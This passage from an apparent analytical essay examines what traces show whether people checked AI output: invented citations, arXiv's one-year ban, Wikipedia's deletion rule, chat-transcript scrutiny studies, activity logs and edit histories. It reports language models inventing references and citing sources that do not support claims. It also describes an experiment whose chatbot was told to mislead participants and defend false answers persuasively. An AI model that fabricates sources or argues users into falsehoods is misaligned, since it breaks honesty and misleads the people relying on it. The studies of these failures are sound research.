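That figure is an excess over a baseline, so it can't be used to identify which references are fake. Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, did identify individual cases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two studies, gives their total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Yet their total is about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, probably in part because Topaz and colleagues tested only references with a PubMed identifier, which many invented references would lack.

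A reference that software cannot find is much weaker evidence than one that a person has confirmed to be invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had put the rate of phantom references in surveys of AI research at 17%. When its software read the papers' source files instead, the rate fell to about 0.14%. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as invented. (The checks were conservative, so some of the other 434 may be fake too.)

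Manually checking a faulty citation can't rule out every innocent explanation. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published the work, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. Whoever cited it may have read the preprint and then used a chatbot that garbled the reference while formatting it. They may also have searched for the reference and been misled by Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

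### Chatbot remarks and unfilled placeholders

Thomas Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gives the example of a paper that still contains the chatbot's question "would you like me to make any changes?" Unless the paper quotes the question on purpose, nobody can have read that passage attentively in its final form. But the leftover question is more direct evidence that the author didn't proofread the text than that they didn't verify it. An author could check every figure in a summary and then paste in a fresh copy with the chatbot's question attached. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Luca Ambrogioni, a critic of arXiv's policy, who points out that a bad paste can slip into the supplement of a long and otherwise good paper.

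A placeholder is more damaging because it concerns the content. Dietterich's example is a note that the data in a table are only illustrative, with an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". If the numbers in the table are still the model's, nobody can have checked them against the experiments and corrected them. The remaining innocent explanation is that the author put in the real numbers and forgot to delete the note, which the laboratory's records could confirm.

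### Real sources that do not support the claim

Suppose the analyst's draft had cited the supplier's annual report for the 12%, but the report gives 2%. A search for invented references would miss the error because the report exists and the link works.

The more obvious a mismatch like this is, the more strongly it suggests that nobody checked. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* mentions computer science articles that cite research on beetles. Anyone who opened those sources would have noticed the mismatch. The 12% is weaker evidence, since the analyst may have opened the annual report and read the wrong row. People also misread and overstated sources long before chatbots, and specialists can disagree about what a paper supports.

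A subtle mismatch between a claim and its cited source is therefore weaker evidence of a skipped check than an invented reference, though it may do more harm. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes the economist Jim Miller, who says that invented references are so obviously wrong that they do not damage the literature, while citing a real work for a claim that isn't in it "is much worse".

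### The arXiv ban

On 14 May 2026 Dietterich announced a penalty for such traces. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model generated, arXiv will ban them for a year. After that, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. His examples of such evidence were invented references, leftover remarks and the placeholder note. Authors may still use AI, and they were already responsible for their papers' contents.

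The Next Web (2026) reports that a section chair must confirm the moderators' evidence before a ban, and that authors can appeal. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder second stage to CERN Courier (2026), saying that the peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three papers.

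Critics doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the research-integrity scholar Reese Richardson noted that the estimates by Zhao and colleagues imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change their habits. Others predicted that arXiv would spare well-connected researchers. Dietterich agreed that "there could be biases in our pipeline", both in the AI-text detector that flags papers for scrutiny and among the moderators, and invited researchers to study them. Another objection was that banned authors would publish elsewhere. Dietterich told Nature that this was no reason to let them post on arXiv.

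The detector affects what the ban can reveal. If it wrongly flags a paper, the paper gets closer scrutiny, but the flag does not count as evidence against its authors. Unless a reader complains, a paper whose AI-written text passes for human is less likely to get that scrutiny, even if many of its references are invented.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, twice the number two years earlier, and has introduced a limit of two per person per month (Avasthi, 2026). It still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

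Other questions concerned co-authors. Miller asked whether an author must check a citation in a language he cannot read when a co-author can read it. Dietterich's announcement suggests he must, since it holds every author responsible for everything in the paper. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether arXiv would ban him if someone added his name to a paper without telling him. According to Sigurðsson, joint responsibility applies only if everyone listed agreed to be an author. When the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would ask the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted it, and might also suspend that person.

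These answers determine who is penalized, but they don't show who skipped the check. The co-author who ran the experiments may have had nothing to do with an invented reference in the literature review.

### Does one trace discredit the whole paper?

Dietterich justifies so heavy a penalty by saying that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". If authors are not checking simple things, he asked in his interview with Nature, "what else are they not checking for?" The biologist David Sanders argues similarly in Grove's article that references are easy to check, so authors who don't check them may not scrutinise their data either. Miller, by contrast, compares an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit.

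Suppose one author in ten checks nothing and the other nine each look up 90% of their references. Each starts with an AI draft that contains one invented reference. The authors who check nothing always leave it in, and the others leave it in 10% of the time. Of the finished papers that still contain it, 53% come from authors who checked nothing. If each draft had two invented references, 92% of the papers that still contained both would come from authors who checked nothing.

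So the number of traces matters a great deal. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, recalls a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Few papers have such a high proportion of unverifiable references. In the arXiv data of Zhao and colleagues, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The ban will therefore mostly affect papers with one or two traces, where Dietterich's inference is weakest.

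Some evidence suggests that manuscripts with invented references are more likely to have other faults. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons. But they also use automated screening, which could explain part of the difference if it flags AI-sounding text.

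However, in a survey of 97 researchers for a study called *GhostCite*, which Tay cites, 41.5% said they copied citation entries without checking them. This reliance can be justified. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons (2026) copies nearly every citation from INSPIRE, a physics database that generates them from real records. Copying citations from a chatbot is much riskier. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Statmodeling, argues that machine-learning researchers mostly know this, so those who don't make time to check a language model's citations evidently do not put accuracy first.

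Dietterich's conclusion is reasonable if it means that readers should stop taking the paper on its authors' word. The results may still be right, and a proof that readers can check for themselves is as good as before. The British Educational Research Association, which publishes several journals, has a more graded policy. It told Grove that suspected inventions call for further scrutiny, "particularly when those errors are numerous", after which editors may reject the paper or ask for corrections.

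### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's volunteers draw a similar inference about individual pages. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but since 2025 administrators of the English edition have been able to delete some AI-generated pages at once. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, this criterion, known as G15, applies when only a language model could plausibly have produced the page and administrators can assume that no person gave it a reasonable review.

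Wikipedia relies on much the same evidence as arXiv: phrases in which the chatbot addresses its user, citations of papers that do not exist, and sources on unrelated subjects. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports the guideline's reasoning that a leftover chatbot phrase shows the submitter did not even proofread. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* explains that stylistic habits such as frequent dashes or promotional adjectives are not enough by themselves for rapid deletion. This restriction makes sense because an editor could check every fact and still leave the dashes in.

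A mistake under G15 does less harm than one under arXiv's rule, because it deletes a page rather than suspending a person. But Wikipedia has since extended the presumption from pages to people. Under its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once the community has established that an editor has a history of using AI, others may undo that editor's contributions without reviewing each one. Because this rule depends on AI use rather than a failure to check, carefully checked edits can be removed too.

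Anyone may restore the material after reviewing it, which may include checking that the cited sources support it. This remedy supplies the missing check, but arXiv's requirement of peer-reviewed acceptance is less certain to do so. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

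### What a clean text shows

Suppose that 10% of authors who do not check their work submit a paper with a reference that looks invented. Suppose also that 0.5% of authors who do check submit such a paper, because a garbled title or a gap in a database makes a real reference look invented. An observer who starts at even odds and finds such a reference should put the probability that the author did not check at 95%. If the observer finds none, the probability that the author did check rises only from 50% to about 53%.

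Most people who skip the check, like those who do it, leave no trace in the finished work. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented citations in 2.6% of the papers at three language-technology conferences in 2025. Many researchers say they copy reference entries without checking them, so the other 97.4% cannot all come from people who looked up every reference.

An author can also remove the traces without testing any of the claims. Tay lists free programs that compare a reference list with scholarly databases. Running one verifies that the cited works exist, but not that they contain what the author attributes to them. Dietterich inferred how authors handle data from how they handle references, and that inference weakens as more authors run such programs. Sigurðsson similarly expects arXiv's own screening tools to be useful only briefly, because AI systems improve and "users react to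 arXiv measures".

### Why these traces are becoming rarer

Miller predicted in June 2026 that invented references would disappear within a few years or even months. In November the science journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky reported that Stanford researchers had retested known weaknesses on 20 models released since mid-2024, and that the newest hardly ever invented references. The result seems to depend on the task and the tools. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without web search invented between 10.2% and 98.4% of the references. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

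Search changes this because the system finds real papers before it writes. In the design Tay describes, a program gives each retrieved paper a label, and the model cites papers by label. Ordinary code rejects any label the program didn't assign. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service. The service flagged seven as especially suspicious, and all seven turned out to refer to real works but contain faulty details.

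Newly published papers do not yet show a decline in invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Papers appear months after their authors write them, and some authors still use chatbots without search.

Leftover chatbot remarks may become rarer too. In a comment on the 4gravitons post, Minas Karamanis says that many people he knows already write papers directly with Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files. They don't paste text from a chat reply, so they can't accidentally include a stray question from the chatbot.

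In the example above, suppose better tools cut the share of non-checkers who leave an apparently invented reference from 10% to 1%, while garbled titles and database gaps still make a real reference look invented in the work of 0.5% of checkers. When an observer finds such a reference, the probability that the author did not check now rises to only 67%. Ruling out the innocent cases by hand would make the evidence strong again, but observers would seldom find such a reference to examine.

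AI outputs still sometimes cite real sources that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical research questions and found that nearly all the works they cited existed. Another AI model read each work's title and abstract and judged that 15.9% of the 4,649 real citations did not support the claim. Some of those works may support the claim elsewhere in the full text.

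## What can a chat transcript show?

The analyst's chat transcript may contain evidence of checking that her briefing lacks. If she typed "The annual report says 2%", a manager who reads the transcript has good reason to think she compared the 12% with something outside the chat. Most replies to a chatbot are less informative. The manager is more likely to find that she asked for a shorter introduction, and then he has to decide what her silence about the 12% means.

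### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin studied real conversations from two collections. They used ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which people had shared publicly, and WildChat conversations with ChatGPT, which users had agreed to have collected. They paired each answer with the user's next message, for a total of 489,283 labelled pairs. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check.

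A language model labelled each of those replies as accepting, checking or challenging. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that applications close on Friday, according to an agency's official notice. "Where does it say that?" is checking, because the user asks for support without offering another answer. "The notice says Monday" is challenging. A user who goes on to ask for help with the form is accepting. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny", which they found in 28.7% of the qualifying replies.

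To test the labels, one person reviewed 200 replies from each group without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. No second person labelled the same replies, so it is unclear how often two people would agree on whether a reply was checking or challenging. The review also did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

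The 81% figure matters most because the accepting label covers about 263,000 replies. If 19% of those labels are wrong, about 50,000 replies are mislabeled. If all of these were really checks or challenges, the scrutiny rate would be about 42%. Some of them probably didn't engage with a claim at all, so the true rate should be lower.

Scrutiny also varies widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the most sceptical tenth showed scrutiny in more than 70% of those replies. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. A wrong growth rate in a draft doesn't give the user an obvious reason to object, as a program that won't run does. The manager can therefore expect few objections in a conversation about a briefing, whoever wrote the briefing.

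### What an accepting reply leaves out

"Accepting" also covers people who check an answer without mentioning it in the chat. The analyst may have found the 2% in the annual report, corrected her own copy of the draft and asked the AI only for a shorter introduction.

Biswas and Lin could study only answers that received a reply, so their study leaves out any answer that ended a conversation. That may be the answer the person copies into her work. If the analyst receives the final draft, closes the chat and spends an hour comparing it with the supplier's accounts, the transcript contains no reply to label.

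Silence is still weak evidence that a person didn't verify a claim, if people who verify are more likely to say something. Suppose 40% of people who verify a claim also question it in the chat, compared with 20% of people who don't verify it. Silence is then 1.33 times as likely from someone who didn't verify, and a question is twice as likely from someone who did. For an observer who starts at even odds, silence raises the probability that the claim went unverified to 57%, and a question raises the probability that it was verified to 67%. The 40% and 20% figures are invented, because nobody has matched a large set of transcripts with records of what the users did elsewhere.

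### Why "Are you sure?" may test nothing

Biswas and Lin label both "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" as checking. But when the analyst asks "Are you sure?", she is only asking the same system that made the claim.

Asking for a source is more useful because the answer may lead the analyst to a document. But the exported conversations do not record whether users opened the sources they received, so a reader would need click records to find out. Asking "Are you sure?" can also help if it prompts the system to search the web. The system may then find the annual report and correct itself, though the analyst is still relying on the system's account of what the report contains.

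A challenge is usually better evidence than a question, because the user must have got a competing answer from somewhere. But Biswas and Lin count both correct and incorrect challenges, and a user who objects may be relying on a faulty memory. A challenge also usually concerns only one claim, so if the analyst corrects the growth rate, she may still not have tested any of the other nine claims.

Asking for a source doesn't always produce one the user can open. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, experts, reports or another authority in 31.9% of qualifying answers, but an explicit web address in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because when a person reviewed about 20 of the supposed appeals to authority, only 67% were real. At that rate, the ratio would fall from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some exports also omit source panels that users may have had on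 their screens.

In these data, users questioned answers slightly more often when the answers appealed to an authority. After adjusting for the topic, the chatbot and other factors, the odds of checking rather than accepting were 1.18 times as high for these answers, and the odds of challenging were 1.07 times as high. These associations don't establish that the appeals prompted the questions, because users may ask for more support on the same subjects where chatbots mention authorities.

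The wording of answers was a poor predictor of how users would respond. A model that used only features of the answer scored 0.551 at distinguishing the three labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the topic, the chatbot, the length of the answer and other details raised the score only to 0.621. An observer who has the chatbot's answer but not the user's reply is therefore unlikely to be able to tell whether the user questioned it.

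### When the chatbot produces a document

The analyst asked for a briefing, and users seem to behave differently when they ask for a finished product rather than an answer to a question. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used its model Claude to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January. About 12% of the conversations produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

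| Behaviour in the conversation | With an artifact | Without | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| User identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| User checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| User questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| User clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| User refines the output | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column.) The smaller group has 1,209 conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The labels are less certain. Anthropic reports that people reviewed 200 conversations that its screening had excluded, but it doesn't report comparing the model's labels with human ones.

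Anthropic offers three explanations for the lower rates of scrutiny. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would fit the idea that fluency reduces doubt. Artifacts may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a screen for an app. Or users may check the artifact outside the chat, by running the program or sending the draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is a strong one, because people make programs and documents to use outside the chat. A programmer can learn more by running the code than by asking the chatbot to defend it. The table also suggests that the largest gap may arise because users who explain their goal and provide examples at the start leave out less of the context the chatbot needs.

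Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* calls the pattern "the artifact effect". The name implies a cause, but the guide notes that the data are correlational. To show that a polished format reduces checking, researchers would have to give people the same claims either as a document or as ordinary chat text, and record what they did both in the chat and outside it.

The table also suggests that a long transcript is weak evidence of verification. Ten rounds of revision may look to a manager like critical review, even if the analyst asked only for a shorter introduction, a warmer tone and a table, none of which could have exposed the 12%. Anthropic counts such requests as "iteration and refinement", which appeared in about 97% of the conversations in which users questioned Claude's reasoning and about 84% of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.16 for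 questioning that appeared in the chat, which is not the same as verification.

### What an assistant can infer about its user

An AI assistant trying to judge whether its user has checked something has much the same evidence as the manager with the transcript, but it must judge before the conversation is over. It can use what the user types and uploads. If the analyst pastes in the income statement and asks why it shows 2%, that is strong evidence that she compared the figures. Uploading the annual report without comment is weaker evidence, because she may not have read it.

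A user's earlier replies also help a little. Biswas and Lin found that the next reply was a check or a challenge 18% of the time after a user accepted an answer, 39% after a check, and 45% after a challenge. Most of this difference seems to arise because users are more critical throughout some conversations, rather than because one objection leads to another. An assistant could reasonably treat an early objection as a sign that this user is paying attention on this task, but the objection would not show whether she had tested a particular claim.

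The assistant usually has no access to the analyst's other windows, her phone calls, her years of experience with the supplier or anything she does after the last message. If it treats silence as a failure to check, it will nag people who have already done the work. Treating silence as confirmation is worse for her manager, because the assistant may then list the 12% in a summary table as confirmed by the analyst. The finished work would then record a check that may never have happened.

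### What AI companies ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

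Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude, as a source of information and advice, to a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People may depend on such a source even when they can't easily verify what it tells them, provided that it is reliable and they adjust their trust to how reliable it is. This is close to justified reliance. By this standard, the analyst should become more careful if she learns that the system often gets company facts wrong.

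According to the same document, Claude should also foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and express no more confidence than it has. But it should avoid unnecessary caveats, condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, and checking in too often during simple tasks. An assistant that asked "Have you verified this?" after every paragraph would encourage checking but would also do what Claude is supposed to avoid.

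OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for ChatGPT's models, describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in August 2026. It added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change bears on a user who repeats an unchecked claim as if it were settled, as the analyst would if she asked for a purchasing recommendation "given the 12% growth". (An update in October 2025 discouraged emotional reliance on the assistant, but that concerns isolation and companionship rather than unchecked facts.)

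An assistant can follow much of this guidance without knowing whether the user has checked its answer. It can link to the annual report, say which figures it found there and which it inferred, and mark the claim it is least sure of. This shows users who haven't checked where to look, and takes only a few seconds of other users' time.

Whether a warning is worth adding depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose the assistant adds a sentence saying it has not compared the growth rate with the annual report, and the sentence takes five seconds to read. Suppose also that half of users have already checked the figure, and that one in ten of the rest respond with a five-minute check that would catch any error. If the figure is wrong 5% of the time and a missed error wastes 500 minutes, each extra check saves 25 minutes on average, or 20 after subtracting the time it takes. The sentence therefore saves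 about a minute per user. Even if 90% had already checked, it would save 12 seconds per user, which is still more than the reading time.

The same sentence about the founding year would waste time, because the year isn't worth a five-minute check. The assistant would do better to work out which claims matter to the purchase than to guess from the analyst's messages whether she has looked them up.

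It would also struggle to learn from the chat whether its warnings work. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer included a suggestion to check the evidence or seek confirmation, users' odds of replying with a check rather than acceptance were about 1.2 times as high, as were their odds of replying with a challenge rather than acceptance. Chatbots may offer such suggestions mainly when an answer is doubtful, so the suggestion may not have caused the difference. If the analyst took the advice, confirmed the figure in the annual report in another window and moved on to the next paragraph, Biswas and Lin's method would label her reply as accepting.

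## What do clicks, edits and time spent show?

A chat transcript doesn't show what the analyst did when she wasn't typing to the chatbot. Software in her browser or word processor can record some of this activity, such as what she copied, what she changed, which links she opened and how long a page stayed on her screen. The manager would then know much more about what she did on her computer, but he would still have to infer whether she tested the 12%.

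### Five patterns in the logs

Liu and colleagues gave 77 people three tasks and a chatbot instructed to mislead them. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's summary contained 11 false details, and its travel advice contained 20. For those two tasks, a person's overreliance score was the share of false details left in the final answer. For the ranking, it was how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

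A browser extension logged clicks, scrolls, keypresses, copies, pastes, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting one second apart. A neural network compressed each window into a short list of numbers, giving similar sequences of actions similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped the similar windows. The researchers assigned each window its user's overreliance score for the whole task. Of the 154 clusters, 54 had scores that held up in data kept back for testing, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. The researchers then read the most typical windows in each cluster to work out what people were doing.

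| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5 to 6 copy-pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | 1 to 3 a minute, sometimes with edits before or after |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start |
| Returning to the AI's answer | Ranking | A look at the answer before each choice, with 3 or 4 window switches in 10 seconds | One look at the answer, then a run of choices made alone |
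| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast, rough scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Precise clicks, typing and deletions in particular places |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then a follow-up question, then acceptance | Not found |

The last pattern makes transcripts harder to interpret. These users doubted the answer and asked about it, which Biswas and Lin would have counted as scrutiny, but still accepted it. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." However, only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot had been instructed to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons. A chatbot without that instruction might have backed down.

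The other patterns can also have innocent explanations. Liu and colleagues point out that people may have taken shortcuts because of the 15-minute limit, and that novices may accept a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge to judge it. Frequent switching between windows looks careless when one window holds the chatbot's answer and the other a form to fill in. But the analyst would produce much the same log if she compared her draft with the annual report line by line, so the manager would need to know what was in the windows.

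The patterns are also hard to apply to a single claim, because each window inherited the score for the whole task, so a careful minute in a careless session counted as careless. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. If the manager learns that the analyst pasted six paragraphs in a minute, he has reason to look more closely at the briefing, but nobody has measured the likelihood ratio he would need to quantify his suspicion.

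### Do people know what is in their own text?

In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what they call information uptake, which is whether people can recognise what their own finished text says. This is narrower than overreliance. They had 62 people write an announcement or a recruitment post of at least 1,500 characters, with a chatbot next to an editable draft. After each person submitted, a language model split the final text into single statements and wrote four-option questions about up to 20 of them. For example, a participant who had announced a club trip might be asked when check-in starts.

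Participants answered 881 of the 1,187 questions correctly and 306 incorrectly. So they failed to recognise about a quarter of the tested statements in a text that they had spent some 22 minutes producing and had submitted moments earlier. (Some of the questions may have been poor, since no person checked them. When participants reported the lowest confidence in an answer, they were right only 10% of the time, although random guessing would give 25%.)

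To predict these results from the logs, the researchers first had to work out which actions concerned which statement. A user might copy the check-in time from a chat reply into the draft and reword it, and it might then move down the screen as the text above it grew. The researchers' program, TraceMind, traces each statement back through the saved versions of the draft and looks for chat passages with the same information. It then uses snapshots of the screen layout to locate the statement at each moment, and collects the mouse movements near it and the edits, selections and pastes that touched it.

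Three models use this material. One is based on mouse movements around the statement, another on the order of actions over the whole session. The third uses 40 measures, such as how often the person returned to the statement or checked the chat before revising it. TraceMind combines their estimates into one probability that the person will recognise the statement.

TraceMind scored 81% on AUROC, which means that, given a random recognised statement and a random unrecognised one, it assigns the recognised one the higher probability about 81% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. A simpler model with no behavioural data, using only the statement's wording, position, origin and task, scored 65%, so part of the difference between recognised and unrecognised statements comes from the statements themselves. TraceMind's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of recognised and unrecognised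 statements it classified correctly, was also 81%.

Going back to a statement was one of the better signs that its author would recognise it, and editing it was also a sign. Among statements that came from the chat, people recognised 68% of those they never edited in the draft, 76% of those they edited once and 79% of those they edited repeatedly. Copying the chatbot's exact words made almost no difference (people recognised 74% of exact copies and 75% of reworded statements). This qualifies the first row of the table above, because what people did with a passage after pasting it was more informative than the paste. These are correlations, and people may return to statements they already care about.

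The traces also provided information that people's own reports did not. Participants were highly confident in a third of their wrong answers, and they had gone back to those statements in the draft less often than to the ones they confidently got right (43% against 57%).

Uptake measures reading and memory. An analyst who reads her briefing attentively will recognise the statement that revenue grew 12%, whether or not she looked at the annual report. If she cannot recognise it an hour later, that is some evidence that she did not check it, because people tend to remember figures they have looked up. Failing to recognise the statement is therefore stronger evidence that she did not check it than recognising it is evidence that she did.

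### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a firm runs a program like TraceMind on drafts in which the author left 10% of the statements unread, and the program correctly classifies 80% of both the read and the unread statements. Out of 100 statements, it flags 8 of the 10 unread ones and 18 of the 90 read ones. Only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, are correct.

A flag has a respectable likelihood ratio of 4, but the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unread statements are, as with AI-text detectors. If half the statements had gone unread, 80% of the flags would be correct.

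TraceMind's own data fall between these cases, because its participants failed to recognise 26% of the statements. Its balanced accuracy and published macro-F1 of 73% suggest that it caught about 92% of the unrecognised statements and wrongly flagged about 31% of the recognised ones, so roughly half of its flags were correct.

How a firm can reasonably use such flags depends on how much harm a false one does. In the example, only 2 of the 74 unflagged statements went unread, so an author can cover most of what she missed by spending a few minutes rereading the 26 flagged ones. But a manager who reprimands her for each flag will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Mei and colleagues recommend using predictions to mark content for possible review rather than to judge what someone knows.

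Several flags on one briefing are also weaker evidence than they look, because they could all have the same innocent cause. Participants in the study had to use an external mouse. If the analyst reads without touching the mouse, or prints the draft, the program could flag nearly everything.

### What time can and cannot rule out

A very short time spent on an output can show that a person did not check it thoroughly, but a long time does not show that they did. If the analyst sent a 1,500-word briefing 40 seconds after the chatbot wrote it, she did not read it all or look anything up, though she may have verified a single figure from memory.

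In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), people suspected of using AI to answer an online survey about privacy and drones took longer than everyone else, with a median of 606 seconds against 372. The researchers had expected people who used AI to finish sooner, since they were presumably trying to save effort. The study recorded copying, pasting, clicks, tab changes and completion times. The researchers suspected AI use when someone repeatedly pasted outside text into the answers, copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, or admitted to using AI.

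The difference was not statistically significant (p = .118, after a correction for running many tests), and the researchers had no independent record of who had used AI. The two groups also came mostly from different recruitment sites. By the study's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, while 145 of the other 153 people came from a rival site, Prolific. The gap may therefore partly reflect how Mechanical Turk workers take surveys, for instance with several jobs open at once. The finding undermines the common practice of screening out poor answers by their speed, but it does not establish that AI makes people slower.

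Other simple counts did no better. Suspected users averaged 72 clicks and everyone else 69. A rule based on frequent tab changes matched the researchers' suspicions in 80% of cases, but flagging nobody would have matched them in 77%, the share of people who were not under suspicion.

Time on screen is a little more informative when a log also shows activity. Among the statements that stayed visible longest in TraceMind's data, participants recognised an estimated 82% of those they had also worked on actively, by returning to them, revising them or comparing the chat with the draft, and 75% of those with little such activity. Someone may have read a paragraph that stayed on screen for ten minutes, or may have been doing something else.

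### Did she open a link or run a search?

A record of the pages someone opened is closer to what the manager wants to know, because an outside source could have exposed the error. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) logged the pages opened by 192 people who each answered eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time, plus links and a Google search panel. Some participants also saw how uncertain the AI was, shown as one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

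People who saw no uncertainty display opened a link on about 56% of the questions and ran a search on 34%. Those who saw the uncertainty diagram opened a link on 32% and ran a search on 25%. One of them said the AI tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. But the scores in the diagram came from the model itself, so studying them was no substitute for checking an independent source.

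Someone who knew only how often each group agreed with the AI would have misidentified the group that checked less. The diagram group checked less, but it agreed with the AI 67% of the time, the same as people who saw no display. The group that saw shaded words agreed more often (73%), though its checking did not fall detectably.

Accuracy did not differ much between the groups either. It was 66% without a display and 65% with the diagram, even though the number of links opened differed greatly. The questions were hard, and people can open a page without understanding it. One participant described verifying carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right, the score expected from guessing between two options.

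The logs also didn't match what people reported. Participants who saw no uncertainty display said that an internet search had informed about half of their answers (48% when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong), but the logs showed searches for only 34% of the questions. Some participants may have exaggerated, while others may have searched in a separate tab or counted the links as internet use. For the same reasons, if the analyst said she had searched but the log showed no search, her manager could not conclude that she was lying.

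### When the edit history contains the correction

The manager could learn little from the correct 2% in the finished briefing because he never saw the draft. Many word processors keep a version history that would show it to him. For example, the history might show 12% in the pasted draft at 2:10 and 2% at 2:25.

Suppose also that 80% of people who verify the claim would make this correction, as in the earlier example, and that 2% of people who don't verify it would end up with the same change, perhaps because they pasted in a newer draft. The ratio is then 40, which few other traces come close to, and an observer who began at even odds should put the probability that she verified the claim at about 98%.

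The history doesn't show whether the analyst checked claims that were right from the start. If she looked up the other nine and found nothing to change, her document looks the same as if she had skipped them. Revisions to tone and layout are no better evidence of checking here than in a chat transcript, though TraceMind suggests they may help her recognise what the briefing says.

Teachers have used such histories more than managers have, mainly to find out who wrote an essay. Reagle's *Reviewing students' version histories for AI* describes a university course in which every assignment must include a link to its history. The English instructor Anna Mills has used a browser extension that reports the time spent on a document and can replay the typing as a video, according to EdSurge's *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* (2024). Grammarly's Authorship tool also tries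 to label each passage. Mills's *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* lists labels including human-authored, AI-generated and "unverified", but all three concern only where the words came from.

### Retyping and software that imitates typing

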